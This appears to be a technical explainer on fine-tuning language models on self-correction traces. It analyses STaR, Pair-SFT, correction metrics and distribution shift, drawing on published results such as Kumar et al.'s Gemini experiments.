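# Why fine-tuning on self-correction traces collapses into making no edits

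## Correction traces and how self-correction is measured

In self-correction, a large language model answers a problem, is told to look for errors, and then writes a revised answer. Self-correction is intrinsic when the model gets no outside signal of whether its first answer was right, such as feedback from a person, a second model, a test suite or an answer key. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) defined the term this way because good outside feedback is often unavailable in practice.

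One way to try to teach self-correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a target text. The training examples are correction traces, each made of a problem, a first attempt and a revision. The hope is that a model trained on thousands of corrected errors will learn to correct its own. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The second answer improved on the first by at most 1.8 points, and they identified two failures. In distribution shift, the model learns to fix the errors in its training traces but not the errors it makes itself. In behaviour collapse, the model learns to give its best first attempt and then change little or nothing.

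Models can also be prompted to correct themselves without any training, but for some years this worked poorly. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 to review its own answers to grade-school word problems (the GSM8K benchmark), its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone works on general tasks, and traced several earlier successes to answer keys used during correction or to weak prompts for the first attempt. Newer models do better where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 logic puzzles in which it had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Reviewing its answers raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%.

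Training a single model to correct its own errors avoids the need to build and run a separate critic, and on many problems no trustworthy critic exists. Kumar and colleagues also argue that the model often already has the knowledge it needs. A strong model may fail to write a proof from scratch but complete part of it when given the rest, so a flawed first attempt should help with a second. Their set-up uses an answer checker only during training, so at test time the model has to judge for itself whether it made a mistake.

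### One trace

Kumar and colleagues print a short example written by a model they trained with reinforcement learning. The model has to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. Its first attempt correctly replaces the three factors with 4, 6 and 8 and multiplies them to get 192, but then states that 192 leaves remainder 1. The correct remainder is 3, since 192 = 27 × 7 + 3. The model then receives a fixed instruction, beginning "There might be an error in the solution above", to correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution. The revision repeats the opening of the first attempt word for word, then reduces 8 to 1 before multiplying, gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and ends with the right answer, 3.

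The instruction hints at an error in the same words whether the first attempt was right or wrong. A model would replace correct answers with wrong ones if it always acted on that hint, and would never fix a mistake if it always ignored it.

### The loss, and what masking does

Write x for the problem, y₁ for the first attempt, p for the instruction and y₂ for the revision. Fine-tuning on a set D of traces then minimises

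$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y_2|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{2,t}\mid x,\,y_1,\,p,\,y_{2,<t}\right)$$

where π_θ is the model with parameters θ, and y₂,<t stands for the revision tokens before position t. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next in the revision. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.99 adds about 0.01. Nothing in the formula mentions correctness. The loss rewards likely reproduction of the target text, and any lesson about fixing errors has to come from the choice of traces.

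*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of exactly this form. But its p includes whether the first attempt was right, so its reviser does not self-correct intrinsically.

The sum runs over the revision only. The first attempt is masked, which means that the model can still read it in the input but it adds no term to the loss. In practice, the training code gives each masked token a dummy label, −100 in the GPT-2 experiments of *Language Re-generation* (2026), and skips it when adding up the loss. Without the mask, the loss would gain the term −Σ log π_θ(y₁,t | x, y₁,<t), which trains the model to write the wrong answer when the first attempt is wrong. *Reviser* (2026), which describes a model that edits text by moving a cursor, also masks planted errors, so that the model learns to delete them without learning to write them.

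Training methods vary. He et al. add a second loss over the whole string, including the first attempt, to preserve the model's ability to answer from scratch. The resulting model often revises itself at great length within a single answer.

Training on revisions changes first attempts even when they are masked, because the same parameters produce both answers. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) updated their models on revision tokens only. In their best configuration, the share of factual questions that Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered correctly on the first attempt still rose from 29.4% to a peak of 39.2%.

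### Two ways to build the traces

Human-written corrections are expensive, so both of the methods that matter here take their traces from the model's own output.

STaR on revisions adapts a loop that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The original has a model write out reasoning for many problems, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, fine-tunes on them and repeats. (It also shows the model the correct answer to problems it missed and asks for reasoning that leads there.) The version for revisions goes as follows:

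1. Sample one or more first attempts at each training problem.
2. Give the model each first attempt with the instruction to revise, and sample one or more revisions.
3. Grade both answers, and keep only the traces that go from wrong to right.
4. Fine-tune on those traces, then return to step 1 with the new model.

Kumar and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who set it out formally, let first attempts come from either the newest model or the frozen original, and let each round of fine-tuning start from either. They also found that the loop can only amplify corrections the model already makes occasionally. With one first attempt and one revision per question, the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B produced no successful corrections in the first round, so there was nothing to train on. The loop needed several samples per question to start.

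Pair-SFT gets around that shortage by constructing corrections from separate answers. It samples many answers to a problem, grades them, and pairs a wrong one as the first attempt with a right one as the revision. Six wrong answers and four right ones allow 24 pairs. A problem can supply traces even if the model has never corrected its own mistake on it, as long as some sample got it right. However, the model did not write the right answer in response to the wrong one. The two may share a method and differ in one line, or they may have nothing in common beyond the problem.

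The ancestor of Pair-SFT is a method from Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, and the differences will matter later. Welleck and colleagues use two models. A generator writes the first attempt, and a separate corrector, often much smaller, learns to improve it. They collect generator outputs in a pool, score each with a value function v (for maths programs, 1 if the program returns the right answer and 0 otherwise), and form a pair wherever one output scores higher than another for the same input. They then draw training pairs with probability proportional to

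$$\exp\big(\alpha\,[v(y')-v(y)]+\beta\,s(y,y')\big)$$

where y is the draft, y′ the better version and s a measure of how similar the two texts are. A larger β therefore favours corrections that stay close to the draft. The corrector trains on these pairs with the ordinary SFT loss, its own outputs go back into the pool, and the cycle repeats.

Kumar and colleagues name two departures from this recipe. Pair-SFT trains no separate corrector, so one model writes both answers, and it does not enlarge the initial set of pairs with multi-turn traces. It runs once, on data fixed before training begins, which is to say on offline data. (On-policy data, by contrast, comes from the model as it currently is.)

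In both methods as described so far, every first attempt in the data is wrong, so the right response to the instruction is always to change the answer. Correct-to-correct traces, in which the first attempt and the revision are both right, add examples of keeping a good answer. Moskvoretskii et al. include them by loosening the filter in step 3, which otherwise keeps a trace only if the revision scores higher than the first attempt. The looser filter also keeps traces in which both were already right. He et al. get a similar effect by asking the model to rephrase its correct answers.

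### Four measures

The self-correction gain, written Δ(t1,t2), is the accuracy of the revision minus the accuracy of the first attempt. It is the main measure in this literature, but it combines corrections and new errors into one net figure, so Kumar and colleagues also report each separately. The fixed share is the share of all problems that go from wrong to right at the revision, and the spoiled share is the share of all problems that go from right to wrong.

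The three are tied together by simple counting. A problem that is right both times adds equally to both accuracies, and a problem that is wrong both times adds to neither. Only the problems that switch are left, so

$$\Delta(t1,t2) = \text{fixed share} - \text{spoiled share}.$$

Take 100 invented problems and three invented models, each of which gets 60 right at the first attempt:

| Model | Right at first attempt | Fixed | Spoiled | Right at revision | Gain |
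|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 9 | 4 | 65 | +5 |

Models A and B have the same gain but behave very differently. A may be repeating every first attempt unchanged. B changes nearly a quarter of its answers, and makes exactly as many wrong as it corrects. Real models behave much like B. On the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers on 12.75% of problems and made correct answers wrong on 13.25%, a net loss of half a percentage point.

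Using an answer key to decide when to stop inflates the measured gain from self-correction. If the loop stops whenever the first attempt is right, no right answers are spoiled, so the gain cannot be negative. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a set of common-sense questions with and without the key. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round without it.

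Some papers report rates where others report shares, and the two are easy to confuse. A rate of repair is a fraction of the wrong first attempts, while the fixed share is a fraction of all problems. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, gives raw counts for changes of answer within a model's reasoning: Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 initially wrong answers and lost 6 of 101 initially right ones. The repair rate is therefore 23%, but the fixed share is 23 out of 202, or 11.4%. Subtract the spoiled share of 3.0% and the gain is 8.4 points. In general, with first-attempt accuracy a, repair rate r and damage rate d (the fraction of right first attempts that the revision breaks),

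$$\Delta(t1,t2) = (1-a)\,r - a\,d.$$

This formula puts strong models at a disadvantage. A model that starts at 90% accuracy and fixes 30% of its errors gains three points, but it loses all three if it also breaks one in thirty of its correct answers.

None of these numbers show whether the model edited its text, because a wrong answer that stays wrong may be an exact copy or a new mistake. Kumar and colleagues therefore also compute an edit distance ratio, which is the edit distance between the first attempt and the revision divided by their combined length. Edit distance is usually the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Two answers of 200 characters each that differ by ten substitutions have a ratio of 10/400, or 0.025, and an exact copy has a ratio of zero.

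A model has collapsed into making no edits when its ratio is near zero on most problems and its fixed share is also near zero, even though many of its first attempts are wrong. A low ratio alone is not enough evidence, because some mistakes need only a small edit, as in the remainder problem above. A high ratio is not proof of successful correction either, since a model can rewrite everything and reach the same wrong answer.

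### When the revision only makes the answer readable

These accuracies all depend on a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the program finds no answer, because the model reached its length limit or left out the required closing line, evaluators usually score the response as wrong. A revision that only adds the missing line then counts as a fix.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) measures how much of the apparent gain from prompted revision comes from changes in whether answers are readable. It splits the gain into three parts that sum exactly to the total. The first part, content, counts only problems where both answers were readable, and equals the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong. The second adds problems whose first attempt was unreadable and whose revision was readable and right. The third subtracts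 problems whose first attempt was right and whose revision was unreadable.

Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.5 points in total on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, of which the content part was 0.7. Measurement errors can also exaggerate a loss. The 2-billion-parameter model of the same family appeared to lose 21.3 points on GSM8K with prompts that tended to cut the revision short, but lost 1.7 with repaired prompts.

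When a first attempt is unreadable and the revision is readable, the model may still have changed its answer. To test for that, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the models had already written, added a short request for the final answer, and allowed only legal answers as output, such as the letters of the options, so every answer was readable. Across the eight combinations of model and task with the most unreadable first attempts, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the content part. On MMLU, the 9-billion-parameter model's gain dropped from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above the content part of 0.7. Chen and colleagues leave open whether some of the unreadable cases involved real corrections or the added request itself helped the model a little.

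There were exceptions. On short factual questions, the content part was small but positive (3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model), and the two smallest models changed readable answers fairly often, mostly making them worse.

These were prompted models, but the problem is, if anything, worse for fine-tuned ones, because the same grader also selects their training data. If the grader marks a first attempt wrong because it can't read the answer, the filter will accept traces that only add a missing answer line. A model fine-tuned on enough of these traces could show a sizable gain in measured self-correction just by learning to include that line.

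## Fine-tuning Gemini on its own revisions: accuracy and size of edits

The finding that fine-tuned models stop editing goes back to an experiment by Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, posted in September 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on four sets of correction traces for MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and compared the results. The model is old, so its scores don't show what current systems can do, but the comparison is still useful. All four runs started from the same model and used the same problems and the same instruction to revise, so differences in the results come mainly from the traces.

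The researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. STaR ran for three rounds and Pair-SFT for one. The researchers tried to give every method the same number of model samples and training steps, and kept the learning rate and batch size the same across runs. At test time the model decoded greedily, always writing the most probable next token, so each problem yielded exactly one first attempt and one revision.

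Each method has two runs, one using only traces that go from wrong to right and one that adds correct-to-correct traces. The runs with the added traces are labeled STaR+ and Pair-SFT+ in the table. The counts in brackets are the published percentages converted to problems out of 500.

| Model | Right at first attempt | Right at revision | Gain (points) | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
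| Before fine-tuning | 52.6% (263) | 41.4% (207) | −11.2 | 4.6% (23) | 15.8% (79) |
| STaR | 55.4% (277) | 41.2% (206) | −14.2 | 5.4% (27) | 19.6% (98) |
| STaR+ | 53.6% (268) | 54.0% (270) | +0.4 | 2.6% (13) | 2.2% (11) |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% (262) | 54.2% (271) | +1.8 | 5.4% (27) | 3.6% (18) |
| Pair-SFT+ | 55.0% (275) | 55.0% (275) | 0.0 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

### Less damage, hardly any more repair

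Before fine-tuning, revising made Gemini's answers less accurate overall. It turned 79 right answers into wrong ones and only 23 wrong answers into right ones.

After three rounds of plain STaR training on successful corrections, the model changed 98 right answers to wrong ones, more than a third of the right answers it had. The number before training was 79. The increase may be chance, but there is no sign of a fall. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the STaR model has no clear understanding of when to change an answer. Its training traces contained no examples of leaving an answer unchanged.

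Like the STaR traces, the Pair-SFT traces contain no right first attempts, yet the model trained on them changed only 18 right answers to wrong ones. The lack of such examples therefore cannot fully explain the damage under STaR. The difference may arise because Gemini wrote the Pair-SFT revisions without seeing the first attempts they are paired with. A model can fit such traces by answering the problem again, and under greedy decoding its second answer will often match the first.

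With Pair-SFT, the model's accuracy gain from revising its answers rose from −11.2 points to +1.8. Of that 13.0-point improvement, 12.2 points came from spoiling fewer right answers (61 fewer) and only 0.8 from fixing more wrong ones (four more). The model could have spoiled fewer answers just by changing less, without getting any better at finding mistakes.

Kumar and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, which prompts a model to evaluate and then rewrite its answer, with no fine-tuning. With this method, Gemini spoiled 4.2% of answers and fixed 3.2%, a net loss of one percentage point. Changing the prompt thus reduced the share of spoiled answers by 11.6 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point reduction from Pair-SFT.

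Some of that damage may have come from revisions whose final answer could not be extracted, since the revision prompt requires a closing line in a fixed format. The paper does not count these separately from wrong revisions.

Pair-SFT+ had the highest final accuracy in the table, 55.0%, but did not correct any answers. Choosing among these models by final accuracy would therefore mean picking Pair-SFT+, despite its failure to self-correct.

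### Whether 1.8 points is more than noise

The gain of 1.8 points for Pair-SFT amounts to nine problems: 27 fixed minus 18 spoiled. Kumar and colleagues report no significance test, but their figures are enough for a sign test, and the calculation that follows is not from their paper. Suppose that revising is in truth as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one. Each of the 45 answers that switched is then like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 27 to 18, in either direction, is

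$$2\sum_{k=27}^{45}\binom{45}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{45}\approx 0.23.$$

A split like this would turn up almost one time in four even if revising brought no real benefit. With 45 switches, the p-value would have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05 only with at least 30 fixes and at most 15 spoiled answers, a gain of three points. For STaR+, which fixed 13 answers and spoiled 11, the p-value is 0.84.

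The sign test also doesn't account for how much the results would vary if the same model were trained again on a fresh sample of traces, and the paper reports only one result for each method. However, the fall in spoiled answers from 79 to 18 is far too large for the choice of test problems to explain. Pair-SFT made the model much less likely to spoil correct answers, but the table gives no good evidence that it made the model better at fixing wrong ones.

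### How much the models rewrote

Kumar and colleagues plotted histograms of each model's edit distance ratios on the test problems. Before fine-tuning, Gemini sometimes made large changes. They write that the fine-tuned models are too conservative and "often make no edits at all", although Pair-SFT still made some. They don't report the share of exact copies, so the evidence is the shape of the histograms.

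This description is hard to reconcile with the 98 answers that the plain STaR model changed from right to wrong. The model also corrected 27 wrong answers, so it must have changed its answer on at least 125 of the 500 problems, compared with at least 102 for the model before fine-tuning.

The mismatch arises because the running text refers to the plain STaR data, while the histograms, according to their labels, show STaR+, which was trained with correct-to-correct traces. The Pair-SFT model in the histograms was trained without those traces. The evidence that fine-tuned models stop editing therefore covers STaR+ and Pair-SFT. Plain STaR has the opposite problem, since it kept changing correct answers.

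The histograms omit Pair-SFT+, which should be the clearest case of the collapse. Its zero fixed and zero spoiled answers do not prove that it copied its first attempts word for word, since rephrasing an answer or replacing one wrong answer with another would also leave both counts at zero. But a model that reworked many of its solutions would very likely change at least one of 500 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. By a standard rule of thumb, zero such changes in 500 problems puts their true rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

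Kumar and colleagues also compared the size of edits in the training traces with the size of edits the trained models made on held-out problems. For STaR+, the two distributions look alike. The trained model made mostly small edits, so its training traces must have contained mostly small edits too, and the model learned to make edits of about the same size.

The two distributions differ for Pair-SFT. This is unsurprising, because the traces join separately written answers, while the trained model mostly stays close to its first attempt. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that Pair-SFT generalises poorly to new problems, and they investigate further by giving the model first attempts from different sources.

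Models differ widely in how much they copy their first answers before any fine-tuning, so we need to know a model's earlier rate before blaming fine-tuning for the copying. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that had not been trained to correct themselves, using programming tasks. Among wrong revisions, 93% of those from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, were nearly identical to the first answer (an edit distance ratio of 0.05 or less), compared with 32% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

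Cho and colleagues then fine-tuned the small Qwen model on a fixed set of examples, some with one attempt and some with two. On its second attempt, the model fixed 1.4% of the problems and turned right answers wrong on 1.2%, a net gain of 0.2 points. With prompting alone, it had fixed 1.4% and turned 0.6% wrong. The same training produced net gains of 0.4 points for a small Llama model and 1.0 for a small DeepSeek model. Qwen was already copying its first attempt before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning didn't change that. Gemini is better evidence of what fine-tuning does, because it edited more freely at the start.

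### Ten attempts instead of two

Kumar and colleagues also had the models revise for up to ten attempts per problem, although the training traces had only two. Before fine-tuning, Gemini's accuracy fluctuated but never exceeded that of its first attempt. Pair-SFT's accuracy did not improve after the second attempt.

A rough calculation, again not from the paper, gives an idea of what steady correction would have looked like. At its first revision, the Pair-SFT model repaired 27 of its 238 wrong answers, a repair rate r of 11.3%, and broke 18 of its 262 right ones, a damage rate d of 6.9%. If it had kept up both rates, its accuracy would have climbed towards the level at which repairs and breakages balance,

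$$a^{*}=\frac{r}{r+d}=\frac{0.113}{0.113+0.069}\approx 0.62,$$

and would have reached about 61% by the tenth attempt. In fact it got no further than the 54.2% of the second.

The model would produce this result if it copied from the second attempt onwards, or if it fixed its easy mistakes first and could not solve the rest however often it tried. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the paper gives no edit distances for the later attempts.

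### Adding correct-to-correct traces

Adding correct-to-correct traces to STaR protected right answers. STaR+ changed 11 correct answers to wrong ones, down from 98 with plain STaR, but it also fixed only 13 wrong answers, down from 27. (Kumar and colleagues write that adding the traces "only results in 0.4% change" in the gain, but 0.4 points is STaR+'s gain, which is 14.6 points higher than plain STaR's.) In Pair-SFT, adding the traces reduced spoiled answers from 18 to 0 and fixes from 27 to 0.

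The added traces contain no wrong first attempts, so a model that could recognise its own mistakes could have learned to keep its right answers and still repair the wrong ones. Both models instead became less likely to change any answer and fixed fewer mistakes, which suggests that they could not tell right answers from wrong ones well enough.

How strongly such traces encourage copying presumably depends on how many there are and where the second answer comes from. The paper is vague about both. It describes the traces only as "tuples with both correct responses", and the ICLR version adds no detail. A trace that repeats one right answer verbatim trains the model to copy, but a trace that joins two right answers Gemini wrote separately trains it to write a new solution with the same result. If the traces were of the second kind, the model could rewrite much of its answer without ever switching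 between right and wrong, and the zeros for Pair-SFT+ would not be evidence of copying.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, varied the mixture directly. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on correct-to-correct traces only, on wrong-to-right traces only, or on both. The results were most extreme on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

| Traces (BoolQ) | Right at first attempt | Right at revision | Right answers that stayed right | Wrong answers repaired |
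|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-to-correct only | 53.8% | 53.8% | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| Wrong-to-right only | 58.8% | 41.5% | 1.3% | 98.9% |
| Both | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% |

The model learned to change its answer almost every time when trained only on wrong-to-right traces, and to keep it when trained only on correct-to-correct traces. It could do either without judging whether the answer was right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the model trained only on correct-to-correct traces kept 99.9% of its right answers and corrected 0.1% of its wrong ones, even though only 26.4% of its first answers were right, about the same as guessing among four options.

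Training only on wrong-to-right traces did less harm on GSM8K, where the answer is a number at the end of a worked solution. The model kept 80.5% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 42.2%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always changes its answer makes every right answer wrong, but on a word problem a model can work through the solution again and arrive at the same number.

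Yang and colleagues also varied the share of correct-to-correct traces on BoolQ, keeping the total number of traces constant and averaging over three random seeds. As the share rose, the model kept more of its right answers and fixed fewer of its wrong ones. Accuracy after revision was highest when the share was about 40%. Kumar and colleagues report only one mixture for each method, so too large a share of these traces may explain why Pair-SFT+ made so few edits. A smaller share might have kept some of the 27 fixes.

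A smaller addition of correct-to-correct traces had a smaller effect in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, by Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained a Llama 3 model to judge its first attempt and revise it if the judgement was negative. To make correct-to-correct traces, they told the model that a right answer was wrong, sampled revisions, and kept the ones that were still right. They added 60,000 of these traces to 250,000 others. When the model misjudged a right answer as wrong, it changed it to a wrong one 45.0% of the time before the addition and 36.1% of the time afterwards. The share of problems it fixed fell only from 7.4% to 7.2%.

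### The same recipe on Qwen and Llama

All five rows of the Gemini table are the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper. The later version adds results for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, but only before training and after training with SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method that Kumar and colleagues propose, so all their supervised results come from Gemini models.

Xiong and colleagues ran STaR with and without correct-to-correct traces on three other models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3-8B-it (a chat model), and Llama-3-SFT (a Llama 3 model with extra training on maths solutions). They did not test Pair-SFT. Each cell below gives the gain in points, then the fixed and spoiled shares in per cent.

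| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | STaR | STaR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | −14.0 (1.4 / 15.4) | −1.2 (5.0 / 6.2) | −0.8 (3.0 / 3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | −5.3 (2.2 / 7.5) | −4.0 (7.2 / 11.2) | −0.2 (3.2 / 3.4) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva Math | −1.5 (1.8 / 3.3) | +0.7 (1.8 / 1.1) | −0.4 (0.8 / 1.2) |
| Llama-3-8B-it, MATH | +1.3 (8.8 / 7.5) | +3.7 (11.4 / 7.7) | +4.4 (11.7 / 7.3) |
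| Llama-3-SFT, MATH | −0.9 (8.5 / 9.4) | −1.8 (10.5 / 12.3) | +0.9 (9.4 / 8.5) |
| Llama-3-8B-it, GSM8K | −15.9 (7.1 / 23.0) | −12.9 (7.9 / 20.8) | −8.7 (8.6 / 17.3) |
| Llama-3-SFT, GSM8K | −7.2 (7.6 / 14.8) | −6.4 (9.0 / 15.4) | −0.4 (8.6 / 9.0) |

Qwen behaved much like Gemini. After STaR+, its gain was within one point of zero on all three tests, and it switched few answers in either direction. Plain STaR, however, raised its fixed share from 1.4% to 5.0% on MATH500 and from 2.2% to 7.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. So fine-tuning taught Qwen to fix some wrong answers, but on OlympiadBench it also spoiled more correct ones, which offset most of the benefit. Correct-to-correct traces again lowered both the fixed and spoiled shares on those two tests.

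The Llama models kept changing their answers. After STaR+, Llama-3-8B-it still switched between right and wrong on 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. Part of this may come from the decoding method. Xiong and colleagues decoded greedily with Qwen, but with Llama they sampled each token according to its probability and averaged over three random seeds, so a revision could differ from the first attempt by chance. Even so, these results are far from the zeros of Pair-SFT+. Xiong and colleagues write that, with or without STaR training, the models tend to modify their answers regardless of whether the answers are right.

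Whether that habit helps or hurts depends largely on how many first attempts are wrong. After STaR+, Llama-3-8B-it gained 4.4 points on MATH, the largest gain in the table, although it changed 32% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 15% of its wrong answers. Its score still rose because 77% of its first attempts were wrong. On GSM8K it spoiled fewer of its right answers (23%) and fixed more of its wrong ones (35%), but it lost 8.7 points because three-quarters of its first attempts were right.

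## Tests that swap the source of the first attempt

After Pair-SFT, Gemini's edits on new problems differed in size from those in its training traces. Kumar and colleagues suspected that the model had trained on mistakes unlike the ones it has to correct, because the original Gemini wrote the first attempts in the traces, while the fine-tuned model revises its own. To test this explanation, researchers can keep the reviser the same and change the source of the first attempts. If this distribution shift is the problem, the model should revise the original Gemini's first attempts better than its own.

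### Two averages of the same loss

Write π_old for the model that wrote the first attempts in the traces, π_θ for the fine-tuned model, and ℓ_θ(x, y₁) for the loss of the fine-tuned model when it revises first attempt y₁ at problem x. Training averages this loss over the old model's first attempts:

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_1)\big]$$

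In use, the model revises its own first attempts, so the average that matters is

$$L_{\text{use}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_1)\big]$$

The gap between the two depends on how much the first attempts have changed. A standard measure of this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then

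$$\big|L_{\text{use}}(\theta)-L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big|\;\le\; M\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is because, on any single problem, the fine-tuned model writes some first attempts more often than the old model did, and the extra probability on these attempts equals the total variation distance. It therefore raises the average loss by at most M times that distance, while the first attempts that became rarer can only lower the average. Swapping the two models gives the same limit in the other direction.

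The bound does not apply to the SFT loss, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. It does apply to a loss that is 1 when the revision is wrong and 0 when it is right, for which M = 1. With a total variation distance of 0.3, the share of wrong revisions could be up to 30 percentage points higher in use than on the old first attempts. It could also be the same or lower, because the distance measures how much the first attempts have changed, not whether the new ones are harder to revise.

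Similar bounds appear in the theory of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that if a program errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε errors when it acts on its own for T steps. A single error can take it into situations that the expert never had to get out of. When they trained a program to play Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program had no examples of escaping from right up against one and often got stuck there.

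The same thing can happen inside a revision. During training, the model predicts each token of the revision from the correct tokens before it, but in use it predicts from the tokens it wrote itself. A low loss on held-out traces therefore doesn't guarantee good revisions. In a pilot with two Qwen3 models, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) replaced a quarter, half or all of the updates of another training method with SFT on verified corrections. Replacing more updates led to a lower loss on held-out corrections. But when the models had to continue from an error by themselves, accuracy was lower at all three proportions than with the other method alone. The pilot used only 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other.

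### How training changes the errors

Fine-tuning can itself widen the gap, because the parameters trained on correct solutions in the target revisions also write the first attempts. As the model learns to avoid some errors in its first attempts, the errors that remain may be of a different kind.

Suppose an old model makes 100 errors, 80 of them arithmetic slips and 20 misreadings of the problem, and the reviser fixes 50% of slips and 5% of misreadings. It then repairs 41 of the 100. Suppose training then removes 60 of the slips from the first attempts and changes nothing else. Of the 40 remaining errors, the reviser fixes ten slips and one misreading, so its repair rate falls from 41% to 27.5%. The total variation distance between the two mixes of errors is 0.3, which allows a fall of up to 30 points, and the actual fall is 13.5. The reviser is as good as before at each kind of error, and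 the number of errors left after revision drops from 59 to 29.

Weak evidence suggests that better models make errors that are harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94.0% of them and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and corrected 45 of 168 (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and corrected 43 of 148 (29.1%). Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly, while weaker ones make more calculation errors.

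With only 30 errors, though, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35% and includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, and the shares for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) are consistent with a total of nine errors but not 30. The test also compares models from three companies, whereas distribution shift concerns one model before and after training.

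Gemini's first-attempt accuracy on the test problems was 52.6% before Pair-SFT and 52.4% after, so there is no clear sign that it made fewer errors. It may still have replaced some errors with others. Its first attempts probably changed more on the training problems, where it had seen correct solutions.

Part of the mismatch exists before training. Pair-SFT has no traces from problems the old model never solves, but many of the wrong first attempts at test time are on problems of this kind. Decoding can add to the mismatch, because researchers have to sample with some randomness to get both right and wrong answers to one problem, and this produces occasional slips. The Gemini tests use greedy decoding, so a first attempt is wrong only if the model's most likely tokens lead to a wrong answer.

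### Old and new first attempts for the same Gemini model

During training, Kumar and colleagues tested the Pair-SFT model on a fixed set of first attempts sampled from the original Gemini and on the model's own first attempts. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the fixed set, both on the training problems and, slightly, on held-out ones, but it got substantially worse at correcting its own attempts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is a significant challenge for methods that use offline data.

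The model improved on first attempts at held-out problems, so it had not just memorised the pairs in its training data. What it learned carries over to new problems, as long as the old model wrote the first attempts.

A model can fit Pair-SFT traces without learning to correct errors, by ignoring the first attempt and solving the problem again. When the first attempt is a wrong answer from the old model, it gets credit for a correction whenever it can solve the problem itself. But it will tend to repeat a wrong answer of its own. Its score on the fixed set therefore rises as it gets better at solving problems, even though it never checks the first attempt for mistakes.

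A useful control would be to have the model solve the same problems from scratch, without the fixed first attempts. If it did as well, the improvement on the fixed set would reflect better problem-solving. Kumar and colleagues do not report this comparison.

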